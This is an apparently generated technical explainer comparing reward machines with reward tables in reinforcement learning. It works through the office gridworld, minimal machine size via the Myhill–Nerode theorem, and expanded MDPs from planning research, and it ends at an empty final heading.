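# Reward machines compared with reward tables: size and sample efficiency

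## What are a reward machine and a reward table?

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that specifies the rewards in reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a program learns to act through trial and error. It reads high-level events, such as "reached the coffee", moves among a small number of internal states, and outputs a reward at every step. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposed reward machines for tasks in which the right reward depends on what happened earlier. A designer could instead write the same rewards as a reward table, with one entry for each situation the learner might meet.

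### Reinforcement learning in brief

The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. The environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, and probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The standard reward is also Markov, since it is a function r(s, a, s′) of a single step. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Many tasks come in episodes, which end when the agent reaches a terminal state.

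The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, each shrunk by a power of a discount factor γ:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

Discounting leads an agent that maximizes return to look for short routes, even when the reward itself does not depend on time. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and the agent receives a single reward of 1 at the end of a task. The discounted value of that reward is 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it, and 0.84 if it needs 17.

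Most work on reward machines builds on Q-learning. The Q-value q(s, a) of a policy is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent that knew the Q-values of an optimal policy could act optimally by picking the highest-valued action in each state. Tabular Q-learning estimates those values in a table with one entry per state-action pair. After a step from s to s′ under action a, with reward r, the agent changes one entry:

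q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new target. To keep exploring, the agent usually takes a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise. The estimates converge to the optimal values if the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

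Murphy works through an example with a corridor of three cells, γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for stepping off the lower end. In the first episode, the agent reaches the exit by chance, and the entry for moving down from the third cell becomes 1. Every other entry stays at 0. The entry for moving down from the second cell becomes 0.9 in the second episode, and the entry for moving down from the first cell becomes 0.81 in the third. The effect of the reward spreads backward by one cell per episode. This is quick in a corridor of three cells, but it can take a great deal of experience in a large environment with one reward at the end of a long task.

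Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy from experience gathered by another. It can do this because its target uses the maximum estimated value over the next actions, whichever action the agent takes next. SARSA, a related on-policy method, uses the agent's actual next action in the target, so it learns the value of the policy in use, including random exploratory moves. Off-policy learning matters for reward machines because some methods, such as counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), train on experience that the agent's current policy did not produce.

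A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer environment steps or episodes to reach a given performance. Computing time is measured separately. Alechina and Logan point out in *Lecture 2*, a set of university slides on reward machines, that learning to play Atari games from pixels takes tens of millions of steps, far more than is practical for a robot.

### A reward that depends on the past

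The standard example in this literature is the office gridworld, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced with the reward machine. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) describes it in detail. The office is a grid of 108 cells (9 by 12). The agent knows which cell it is in and can move up, down, left or right. Each move succeeds unless a wall blocks it, in which case the agent stays where it is. Some cells trigger one of eight events: coffee, mail, office, decoration, and four marked locations A, B, C and D. There are two coffee cells, six decoration cells, and one cell for each of the other events. Stepping on a decoration breaks it, which in most tasks ends the episode in failure. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi,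 2025) extends the example with larger maps and with moves that sometimes don't go in the intended direction.

Suppose the task is to bring coffee to the office, with a reward of 1 on delivery. Two agents make the same final move into the office cell, but only one has been to a coffee cell. That agent should get 1 and the other 0. The state (the cell), the action and the next state are the same for both agents, so no function r(s, a, s′) can return both rewards. The reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the history, the sequence of events so far in the episode.

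The policy has the same problem. In one run given by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, the agent starts at cell (4, 6), with coffee one cell to its left at (3, 6) and the office two cells below the start at (4, 4). At (4, 6), the agent has to go left before it has the coffee and down afterwards. A policy that depends only on the cell has to treat both visits the same way, so the best it could do on this route is choose at random between left and down.

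Rewards of this kind are common outside toy examples. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) describes a care robot that should be rewarded for making sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Whether a pill at noon is good or bad depends on when the patient took the last one.

### Labels and the machine

A reward machine takes labels as input rather than cells. A labelling function L(s, a, s′) maps each step of the environment to a label, which is the set of high-level events true at that step. Eight events could form 2⁸ = 256 different sets, but no cell in the office triggers more than one event. Only nine labels therefore occur, one for each event and the empty label for the 94 cells that trigger no event.

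The machine itself has five parts:

- a finite set U of machine states;
- a start state u₀ in U;
- a set F of terminal states, outside U, which end the task (F may be empty if the task never ends);
- a transition rule δᵤ, which takes the current machine state and a label and returns the next machine state;
- a reward rule δᵣ.

The machine starts each episode in state u₀. After each step the agent takes, the labelling function computes a label, the transition rule updates the machine's state, and the reward rule produces the reward.

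For coffee delivery two machine states are enough. The whole machine fits in six lines:

| Machine state | Label | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ | any other | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | office | end | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | any other | u₁ | 0 |

In the run above, the agent moves left onto the coffee, left again into a wall, right, down, and down into the office. The labels are coffee, coffee, empty, empty, office. The machine goes to u₁ on the first move, stays there for the next three, and ends the episode on the fifth with a reward of 1. If the agent had gone straight down from the start, it would have reached the office while the machine was still in u₀ and received no reward.

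The other machine that recurs in this literature rewards the delivery of both coffee and mail, and it has four states. The agent starts in u₀ with neither item. Collecting coffee first leads to u₁, and collecting mail first leads to u₂. Collecting the other item then leads to u₃ in either case, because the order makes no difference to any later reward. The office label in u₃ ends the task with a reward of 1. Each state also has a loop to itself for labels that change nothing, so the machine has nine edges in all. This basic version ignores decorations, but Alechina and Logan draw one in which a broken decoration ends the task with a reward of minus infinity.

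Both machines above are simple reward machines, whose reward rule takes a machine state and a label and returns a number. In the general form defined by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) in *Reward Machines*, each machine state outputs a reward function r(s, a, s′), which is applied to the agent's latest step. They need this form for a simulated running robot with six joints. The robot receives a reward of 1000 for each lap between two points and a small penalty at every step for using force. The penalty depends on the exact action, which no label records, so a simple machine could not produce it. Every simple machine can be rewritten as a general one by letting each state's reward function look up the label first. But the number of machine states is a less reliable measure of size in the general form, because a machine with one state can express any Markovian reward by storing the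 entire reward table in that state.

Definitions also differ in how they count endings, so the same task can have different quoted sizes. In the 2018 paper, the reward depended on the pair of machine states before and after a transition. Success and failure therefore needed different end states to receive different rewards, and those end states counted as ordinary members of U. The coffee machine had four states and the coffee-and-mail machine had five. The later definition moves the endings into F, which reduces the coffee machine to two states and the coffee-and-mail machine to four. This report uses the later definition for |U|. Current papers use both styles. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) attaches the reward to a machine state and a label, while *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026)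 attaches it to a pair of machine states and has separate accepting and rejecting states.

### Three ways to write one reward

Thiébaux and colleagues use an example small enough to write out in every form. The environment has two states, s₀, where some property p is false, and s₁, where p is true. The agent starts in s₀ and gets a reward only the first time p becomes true.

The most literal way to write this down is a history-indexed reward table, which lists a reward for every possible history up to some fixed length. The rewarded histories are s₀ s₁, s₀ s₀ s₁, s₀ s₀ s₀ s₁, and so on, for as long as the agent might stay in s₀. The table must also include the unrewarded histories. Because every history has its own line, writing the table takes no insight into the task, but the table gets longer with every step that an episode may last.

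The second form is a table over augmented states, each of which pairs an environment state with a memory value. Here the memory needs only one bit, which records whether p was true at an earlier step. Two environment states and two values of the bit make four augmented states, and only the one in which p is true now and was never true before carries a reward. The designer has to work out what the bit should record. Thiébaux and colleagues stress that building a process over augmented states by hand can be very difficult, and that its size affects how well many solution methods work, so they and earlier researchers looked for ways to generate it automatically from a description of the rewarded behaviour.

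The third form is the reward machine with its labelling function. Two machine states are enough. In the first, the label p produces the reward and moves the machine to the second, which never produces a reward.

The second and third forms contain the same memory and hardly differ in this tiny case, but they do differ in the office example. There, a table over pairs (s, u) of a cell and a machine state combines the layout of the building with the rule of the task, and repeats the rule wherever the layout makes it relevant. The machine's six lines mention no cells, so moving the coffee station changes the labelling function but not the machine. However, the machine determines a reward only together with a labelling function, which somebody has to supply and which any fair count of size should include.

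### Why pairs restore the Markov property

If the agent tracks the machine state u as well as the environment state s, transitions and rewards no longer depend on earlier steps, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are the pairs (s, u). Suppose the agent is in (s, u), takes action a and lands in s′. The label is L(s, a, s′), so the next machine state is δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and the reward depends only on u and that step. The probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) is p(s′ | s, a) if u′ is that next machine state, and zero otherwise. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected discounted return in this MDP as in the original problem with its machine, so an optimal policy for one is optimal for the other.

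The construction is older than reward machines. Thiébaux and colleagues credit it to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, who in 1996 described rewarded behaviour in a temporal logic (a formal language for statements such as "p has held ever since q"). They then translated the result into an equivalent MDP with expanded states. By 2018 a popular method in reinforcement learning was to turn a logical formula into a finite-state machine, reward the agent whenever the machine reached an accepting state, and run a standard algorithm on pairs of environment state and machine state.

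That last step is the cross-product baseline. It is ordinary reinforcement learning on the pairs (s, u), each treated as a single state with no internal parts. With Q-learning the table has an entry q(s, u, a) for every cell, machine state and action, and the update is the familiar one:

q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a) ]

The algorithm keeps any guarantee it has for MDPs, so tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy. However, the baseline makes poor use of the information in the machine. If the agent enters the office without coffee, the update changes the entry for that move in u₀, where the move earned nothing. The entry for the same move in u₁ keeps its starting value, even though the six lines above show that the move would have earned 1 with coffee. Alechina and Logan say the agent cannot look ahead in the machine, so it must happen to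 pick up the mail before it learns that doing so completes a stage of the task.

### Why show the machine to the learner?

Toro Icarte and colleagues opened their 2018 paper with an argument against this waste, and repeated it almost word for word in the longer paper that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2022. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the reward function. Assuming that the transition probabilities are unknown is reasonable, because nobody may know how the world will respond. The assumption about the reward function is harder to justify, because an artificial agent has no natural sense of reward and somebody has to program one, even for a robot in the real world. Programmers usually hide this code in a black box that the agent can query for the current reward but cannot inspect, when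 they may as well let the agent see it.

A reward machine gives the learning algorithm the reward function in a form that exposes its transition and reward rules. The algorithm can apply these rules to any machine state and label, including combinations the agent has never encountered. The 2018 paper introduced a first algorithm that used them, Q-learning for reward machines. The later paper simplified the definition and added two methods, CRM and hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM).

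The argument is persuasive where a person wrote the reward as explicit rules, as in the office example. It is less persuasive where the reward comes from human ratings or demonstrations, since there may be no readable program to reveal. It also depends on correct labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that event detectors never make mistakes, which they concede is unrealistic in many real problems. If a detector sometimes fails, it is unclear which state the machine should move to next.

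## How much smaller is a reward machine than a reward table?

How much smaller a reward machine is depends on which kind of table it replaces. A table with one row per history grows exponentially with the length of the episode, while a machine for the same reward may need only a few dozen entries. A table over augmented states, with a good choice of memory, is only a few times larger than the machine. The coffee-and-mail task in the office gridworld is small enough to work out both comparisons in full.

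### Counting the entries

A history-indexed table over labels has one row for every sequence of labels up to the episode length H. With k possible labels there are k sequences of length one, k² of length two, and so on, so the number of rows is

k + k² + … + kᴴ = k (kᴴ − 1) / (k − 1)

A simple reward machine has one entry for each pair of a machine state and a label, which makes |U| × k entries. Each entry gives the next machine state and the reward. Both the table and the machine also need the labelling function. In the office, a label depends only on the cell where the agent arrives, so a list of 108 labels, one per cell, is enough to specify this function.

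The coffee-and-mail task has nine labels, and its machine has four states. For episodes of up to 20 steps, the table has 9 + 9² + … + 9²⁰ rows, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁹. The machine has 36 entries. Every reward is 0 or 1, so the table could store each one in a single bit, but it would still fill 1.7 million terabytes. The machine and the 108 labels fit in 72 bytes, at four bits for each machine entry and each label.

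These figures overstate the machine's advantage, because most of the table's rows describe sequences that no agent could produce. The agent moves one cell at a time, so it cannot jump between distant landmarks. A fairer table would list only histories that can occur. From a fixed start, with four moves that always work as intended, there are at most 4ᵗ different histories after t steps, so a table covering 1 to 20 steps needs at most 4 + 4² + … + 4²⁰ rows, or about 1.5 × 10¹². A table of that size keeps only one in nine million of the original rows, but it still has about 40 billion rows for every entry in the machine.

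Merging labels also shrinks the table. Decorations and the locations A to D don't matter in the basic version of the task, so a designer could keep coffee, mail and office and treat everything else as one label. With k = 4, the machine has 16 entries and the table again has about 1.5 × 10¹² rows. This matches the earlier row count only because the office has four moves and the task has four relevant labels. Merging reduces the base of the exponential, but the table still grows exponentially with H.

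Without labels, a designer would have to list sequences of raw states and actions. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, give an upper limit of |S|ᴴ |A|ᴴ⁻¹ sequences, each with H states and an action between consecutive states. For the office with H = 20, the limit is about 1.3 × 10⁵². Such a table needs no labelling function, but that saves only 108 entries.

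### Which histories can share a machine state

The history table can be written as a reward machine shaped like a tree, with one state for each history shorter than H and a new branch for each label. The tree has 1 + k + … + kᴴ⁻¹ states with k entries each, so it has as many entries as the table has rows. A smaller machine has to merge branches, and its size depends on how many histories can share a state without changing the rewards.

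Two histories are equivalent, and can share a state, if every sequence of labels that might follow produces the same rewards after either one. Rewards the agent has already received don't matter.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a standard result about finite-state machines, connects this idea to size. It is best known for machines that accept or reject a string, but *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) gives a version for Mealy machines, which produce an output at each step. A finite machine exists if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent histories, and the smallest machine has one state per class. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that simple reward machines are Mealy machines except for their terminal states. The theorem therefore gives the smallest possible |U|, as long as the count leaves out histories in which the task is already over.

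If two histories leave a machine in the same state, the machine will output the same rewards after both, whatever labels come next, so the histories must be equivalent. Histories from different equivalence classes therefore need different states, and a machine needs at least as many states as there are classes. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) proves the same bound for machines that accept or reject.

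To show that one state per class is enough, we can use the classes themselves as the machine's states. When the machine reads label ℓ after history h, it moves from the class of h to the class of hℓ (h followed by ℓ). The next state is the same for every history in a class, because any continuation that separated hℓ from h′ℓ would, with ℓ put in front, also separate h from h′. The reward for reading ℓ is the same across the class by definition.

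In the coffee-and-mail task, three short continuations are enough to find all the classes. The table gives the reward at the end of each one:

| History so far | office | mail, office | coffee, office |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither item | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| coffee only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| mail only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both items | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No two rows are the same, so any machine for this task needs at least four states. Any continuation earns the same rewards after two histories in the same row, because later rewards depend only on which items the agent has. For example, "coffee, mail" and "mail, A, empty, coffee" are in the same row despite their different order and length. The four-state machine is therefore the smallest possible.

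Equivalence requires equal rewards, so small changes in reward values can add states. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) uses a mining task in which the agent receives a reward of 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. The machine needs separate states to record which metal the agent found. If both rewards were 1, a single state could cover both cases.

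### Shrinking a machine that is too large

A designer's first machine may not be the smallest. For example, someone might write the coffee-and-mail machine with five states, using separate states for "coffee and then mail" and "mail and then coffee". A standard procedure removes the extra state, starting by grouping states that give the same reward for every label. The two states with both items give a reward of 1 for the office label, so they form one group. The other three states give no reward for any label and form another.

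The procedure then splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same label. The mail label leads to the rewarding group from "coffee only", and the coffee label leads there from "mail only". Neither label leads there from the start state, so the non-rewarding group splits into three. The two rewarding states behave identically on every label and stay together. No further splits are possible, so the four groups become four states.

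For machines that accept or reject, *Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019) states that merging equivalent states takes time polynomial in the number of states, and that the smallest machine is unique apart from the names of its states. This time bound depends on the size of the machine the designer starts with, so starting with the full history tree would mean processing all its branches.

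A different definition of "smallest" can give an even smaller machine. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) calls two machines policy-equivalent if their optimal policies produce the same behaviour in a given environment, and looks for the one with the fewest states among equivalent machines. In a one-row corridor with coffee at the left end, the office at the right end and the mail between them, an agent that fetches coffee and heads for the office will pass the mail anyway. The two-state coffee machine then produces the same optimal behaviour as the four-state coffee-and-mail machine, although the two machines give different rewards for some histories. This reduction depends on the map and would disappear if the mail moved to a side room.

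### Episodes of any length

A history table needs a fixed horizon. The 1996 planning paper *Rewarding Behaviors*, by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, rules out listing the reward for each history because there are infinitely many histories. A table that stops at H steps has no row for a longer episode. Raising the horizon from 20 to 21 makes the office table about nine times larger, while the machine still has 36 entries.

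Loops keep a reward machine small. An agent might wander for a thousand steps before it finds either item, but the label at each of those steps takes the machine from u₀ back to u₀. The lap reward for the simulated running robot can continue indefinitely with only two machine states, one for each direction of travel, because the machine alternates between them for as long as the robot runs. The robot's episodes last 1000 steps, so even with only three labels (A, B and neither), a history table for the laps would have about 2 × 10⁴⁷⁷ rows.

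Loops help only if there are finitely many classes. Thiébaux and colleagues mention a reward for taking equal numbers of steps to the left and to the right. An agent three steps too far left needs three extra steps to the right, and an agent four steps too far left needs four, so every difference is a separate class. No finite machine can produce this reward for episodes of unlimited length. Over 20 steps, however, the difference can take at most 41 values. A machine with 41 states and two labels has 82 entries, while the history table has about two million rows. Like the table, though, this machine works only for a fixed horizon.

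### Tables over augmented states

A table with 10¹² or 10¹⁹ rows is too large to write out by hand, so the realistic alternative to a reward machine is a table over augmented states. The table's size depends on what the states include as memory, and the best choice is the state of the smallest machine.

Moves in the office are deterministic, so the cell, the machine state and the action together determine the reward. A table over these triples has |S| × |U| × |A| = 108 × 4 × 4 = 1,728 entries. Many entries are redundant because the reward depends only on the machine state before the move and the cell the agent reaches. A table indexed by those two has only 4 × 108 = 432 entries. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* uses the same simplification, with the machine's part of the reward depending only on the machine state and the environment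 state the agent reaches.

The table also needs a rule for updating the memory. A designer can write the next memory value into each of the 432 entries, or store the rule separately as 36 entries for machine states and labels, plus the 108 cell labels. The second option already includes most of the reward machine, so the comparison is between the 432-entry table and the machine with its labels, which has 36 + 108 = 144 entries. Together, the machine and its labels are a third the size of the arrival-cell table and a twelfth the size of the table over (s, u, a).

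For any task whose labels depend only on the arrival state, the ratio of the arrival-state table to the machine with its labels is

|U| |S| / (|U| k + |S|)

This is always less than |U|, and also less than |S| / k. The saving for coffee and mail therefore stays below a factor of four, however large the building is. On a grid of 10,000 cells, the table has 40,000 entries and the machine with its labels has 10,036. The formula does not include the episode length H, so the saving is not exponential in H.

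Reward machines become smaller relative to reward tables when several tasks share a labelling function. Toro Icarte and colleagues train agents on four office tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, patrolling A to D, and delivering both items, in each case without breaking a decoration. If the patrol has a fixed order, the machines need 2, 2, 4 and 4 states. Separate tables would have 12 × 108 = 1,296 entries. The machines have 12 × 9 = 108 entries and can all use the same list of 108 labels, for a total of 216, one sixth as many.

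The comparison changes again when the environment has infinitely many states. In the water world, another test environment from Toro Icarte and colleagues, colored balls bounce around a box and the agent has to touch them in a given order. The positions and velocities are real numbers, so no table could list all the states. The machine only has to track which colors the agent has touched, so its size stays finite. But a list of cells can no longer supply the labels, so someone has to write a collision detector, and the number of machine entries doesn't measure how hard that is.

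Writing the reward as a machine instead of a table does not shrink the learner's table of action values. For this task, tabular Q-learning over the pairs (s, u) stores 1,728 values either way, so a smaller reward description does not necessarily reduce the number of samples needed.

### Flags and windows

The factor of three assumes that the table's memory distinguishes only the four classes. A designer who hasn't worked out those classes might instead use one flag per event to record whether it has happened yet. Eight flags have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, which is 64 times as many memory values as the task needs. Only the coffee and mail flags affect the reward, and keeping just those two gives four combinations, which match the machine's four states.

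Another generic choice is a window that holds the last n labels. With nine labels it has 9ⁿ possible values, counting the time before the start as empty labels. The sizes for the office are:

| Memory | Possible values | Entries, indexed by arrival cell | Enough for coffee and mail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| machine state | 4 | 432 | yes |
| eight event flags | 256 | 27,648 | yes |
| last 3 labels | 729 | 78,732 | no |
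| last 5 labels | 59,049 | 6,377,292 | no |

The window is both larger and less useful than the flags. If the agent picks up both items and then walks through six empty cells, a window of five labels contains only empty labels. It looks the same as the window of an agent that never found anything, although only the first agent should be rewarded for stepping into the office next. A longer window fails in the same way after a longer walk. To work for a whole 20-step episode, the window has to hold all 19 labels before the last move. That gives 9¹⁹, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, possible values, so the table is about as large as one that stores the full history.

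Flags also don't record order. Collecting coffee and then mail sets the same two flags as collecting mail and then coffee, so the flags can't be used to reward only the coffee-first order. A patrol that repeatedly visits A, B, C and D sets all four flags in its first round. After that the flags never change, so they no longer show which location comes next. The patrol machine tracks the next location with four states in a loop.

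A window of recent labels is enough for some rewards. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for delivering coffee within k steps of a request. Requests more than k steps old no longer matter. Even then, a counter for the steps since the last request is much smaller than a window containing every label since that request.

### Small expanded MDPs in planning

Early researchers on planning with expanded MDPs also tried to store as little history as possible. They computed a policy from known transition probabilities instead of learning one by trial and error. Bacchus and colleagues noted that storing complete histories makes the state space grow exponentially with the horizon, even for a reward that needs only one bit of memory.

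Their translation attaches a temporal-logic formula to each environment state to summarize the relevant history. It finds these formulas by working backward from the reward condition. Suppose the agent earns a reward whenever Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. For the current state to earn the reward, the previous state must satisfy "P was true one step ago", and the state before that must satisfy "P is true now". The method collects these conditions, then works forward from the start, creating only the combinations of state and formula that the agent can reach.

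With two properties, P and Q, there are four environment states. If Q is false, no reward is due now, so the expanded state only has to record whether P was true one step ago. If Q is true, it also has to record whether P was true two steps ago. If any state can follow any other, two environment states have two versions each and two have four, which makes 12 expanded states.

The figure is 12 partly because Bacchus and colleagues attached rewards to states. A simple reward machine attaches them to transitions, which Toro Icarte and colleagues note sometimes takes fewer states. In this example, the memory before each move needs to hold only the current and previous values of P. The environment state already shows the current value, so four environment states and two possible previous values make eight pairs. A machine that reads only labels needs four states to store both values of P. Only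 half of the resulting 4 × 4 = 16 pairs can occur, because in the other half the machine and environment states would have different current values of P.

The product |S| × |U| can therefore exceed the number of augmented states an agent will meet. In the office, an agent on a coffee cell always has coffee, and an agent on the mail cell always has mail. The task ends when the agent reaches the office with both. These facts rule out 7 of the 432 pairs of cell and machine state, leaving 425.

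Thiébaux and colleagues defined minimality precisely for planning. An expanded MDP is minimal if the agent can reach every state in it, and if no two states share both an environment state and the same rewards on all feasible continuations. This is close to the Myhill–Nerode condition, but it compares histories only if they end in the same environment state, and it ignores futures that cannot happen. For example, if a wall sealed off the mail room, no agent could complete the coffee-and-mail task, so the minimal expanded MDP would not need any memory. The smallest reward machine would still have four states.

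Checking which futures are feasible can take a lot of computation, so Thiébaux and colleagues also defined a weaker standard, blind minimality, which compares rewards on all continuations, feasible or not. This suits planners that build the expanded MDP one step at a time and can't look far ahead. Their method writes the reward as a formula in a logic about the future and rewrites the formula after every step, keeping only what could still affect later rewards. If the reward is given the first time p becomes true, the formula stays the same until p occurs and then becomes trivially true. Histories with the same remaining formula share a memory value.

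They also reported how the minimal expanded MDP grows for different rewards. In these examples there are n properties, and the size is relative to the original set of environment states:

| The agent earns a reward when | Growth of the minimal expanded MDP |
|---|---|
| all n properties are true together for the first time | constant factor |
| the n properties hold in sequence from the start | proportional to n |
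| one property holds and the next on the list holds a step later | polynomial in n |
| all n properties were true n steps ago | exponential, 2ⁿ |

The last row shows that for some tasks even the smallest memory is exponentially large. The sizes apply to environments where any state can lead directly to any other, and may differ in other environments.

Thiébaux and colleagues found that the more careful of the two 1996 translations was supposed to produce a minimal MDP but did not always do so. When two formulas give the same reward, it may not matter which one the agent has satisfied, but the translation kept the cases separate. In a test with n such formulas, the size of its MDP relative to the original grew in proportion to n, while the forward-looking method never needed more than three times the original number of states. Similarly, in an elevator problem, the older translation separated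 states by which passenger had just arrived, while the forward-looking method recorded only the passengers still waiting for delivery.

*Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) proposed building the memory from a separate automaton for each reward formula. A designer who adds a formula only has to minimize the new automaton and attach it to the existing MDP, and according to the paper, the result stays minimal. That claim may not always hold when formulas have equal rewards, because separate automata record which formula the agent satisfied even when this has no effect on later rewards.

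An agent may need fewer memory values if it can reuse them in different environment states. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes*, study environments with a hidden mode that affects rewards. They group modes separately for each visible state, splitting a group whenever its members differ in their immediate rewards or lead to different groups. In one test, this reduced 216 combinations of visible state and mode to 25. An agent that knows its starting group needs only as many memory values as the largest number of groups at any one visible state. By the same count, the 12 expanded states in the P and Q example need four memory values, because no environment state has more than four versions.

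The proof does not apply directly to most reward machines. Zhang and colleagues assume that every visible transition rearranges the hidden modes without merging any. Picking up coffee violates that assumption, because an agent without coffee and an agent that already has it end up in the same machine state.

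## When does the machine itself become large?

A reward machine becomes large when future rewards depend on many separate facts about the past. For a fixed horizon, it never needs to be larger than the history table, since the history tree is itself a machine of the same size. However, most reward functions have no machine much smaller than the table. The office machines are small because rewards in their tasks depend on very little of what the agent does. Other tasks can be described in one sentence but need machines with millions of states, and some need infinitely many. Several richer formalisms can describe such tasks briefly, although the learner may still have to handle just as many memory values.

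### Most reward functions have no small machine

Suppose a machine has n states, reads k labels and can output m different rewards. Its transition table has nk entries, one for each pair of state and label. Each entry holds one of n next states and one of m rewards, so there are nm ways to fill it and at most (nm)ⁿᵏ machines of this size. If there are more reward functions than machines, some functions have no machine that small.

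Take two labels, episodes of exactly 20 steps, and a reward of 0 or 1 that arrives only at the end. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 label sequences, and each can earn either reward, which makes 2^1,048,576 reward functions. A machine with n states can take at most (2n)²ⁿ forms. For n = 2¹⁵ = 32,768, that limit is

(2¹⁶)^(2¹⁶) = 2^(16 × 65,536) = 2^1,048,576

This equals the number of functions. With fewer states, there are fewer machines than functions, so at least one function needs at least 32,768 states.

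Such functions are common. There are at most 2^491,520 machines with 16,384 states, which is half that size, so at most one function in 2^557,056 has a machine that small.

The full tree for these episodes has 1,048,575 states, but fewer are enough. After 17 steps only three labels remain, which allow eight endings and 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign rewards to them. Histories with the same assignment can share a state, so the 131,072 histories of that length need at most 256 states. Merging the last few levels in this way means that any function of this kind needs at most 131,347 states.

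Fewer states do not necessarily mean less storage, though. A machine with 32,768 states has 65,536 entries, and each entry takes 15 bits for the next state and one bit for the reward. The total is 2²⁰ bits, the same as a table with one bit per sequence. The saving in the office came from regularity in the task; for example, the order of coffee and mail makes no difference. A reward function chosen at random has no such regularity.

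### Two short tasks with exponential machines

Some tasks have a regular structure that is easy to describe but requires many states in a finite-state machine. One example is collecting n different items in any order and then delivering them. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* that the machine needs one state for each subset of completed subtasks, or 2ⁿ states, and that the agent may have to compare up to n! orders to find the best one.

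No smaller machine can represent this task. If two histories leave the agent with different sets of items, one set contains an item that the other lacks. If the agent then collects every other item and goes to the delivery point, it earns the reward after one history but not the other, so the two histories can't share a state. The coffee and mail task is the case n = 2, with four states.

The second task rewards the agent whenever an event happened exactly n steps ago. Before each step, the machine must store whether the event occurred at each of the last n steps, because each of these facts determines a later reward. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns, and each needs its own state.

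Small changes to either task remove the exponential growth:

| The agent earns a reward for | States needed | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delivering n items collected in a fixed order | n + 1 | 11 | 21 |
| delivering n items collected in any order | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| each step when the event happened within the last n steps | n + 1 | 11 | 21 |
| each step when the event happened exactly n steps ago | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

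With a fixed order, the machine only tracks how far the agent has got. To check whether an event occurred within the last n steps, it only needs to count the steps since the most recent occurrence.

Even the machines that grow exponentially with the number of items are much smaller than a history table, which grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With 20 items, a delivery point and an empty label, there are 22 labels, so the any-order machine has about 23 million entries. If items are collected one at a time, the shortest successful episode takes 21 steps, and a history table for that length has about 1.6 × 10²⁸ rows.

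A machine can also be large because it has many labels. In the water world, an agent can touch several balls at once, so six colors allow 2⁶ = 64 labels, of which 32 contain red and 32 contain green. For the task "touch red, then green", a machine that lists labels individually needs 64 edges, 32 for each of its two transitions. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) instead puts a logical formula on each edge, such as "red is true", so the machine needs only two edges.

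### Counting without a limit

Toro Icarte and colleagues give a general condition for a reward machine to exist. The reward must depend only on which of finitely many regular expressions the history matches. A regular expression is a pattern built from sequence, choice and repetition, and these are exactly the patterns that finite-state machines can recognize. Rewards that depend on an unlimited count of the agent's visits to a state don't meet this condition.

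*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small gridworld. One cell shows the letter A for the first N visits and then changes to B, where N varies between episodes. The agent must see A all N times, see B, and then visit a cell marked C exactly N times. As in the earlier example of left and right steps, every count needs its own state, so no finite machine is enough.

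If the count has a maximum, the machine is finite again. For N up to 20, it needs 21 states for the number of As so far and another 20 for the number of Cs still to come, or 41 in all. Training episodes usually have a maximum length, so an infinite machine is rarely necessary.

### A short description can still have many memory values

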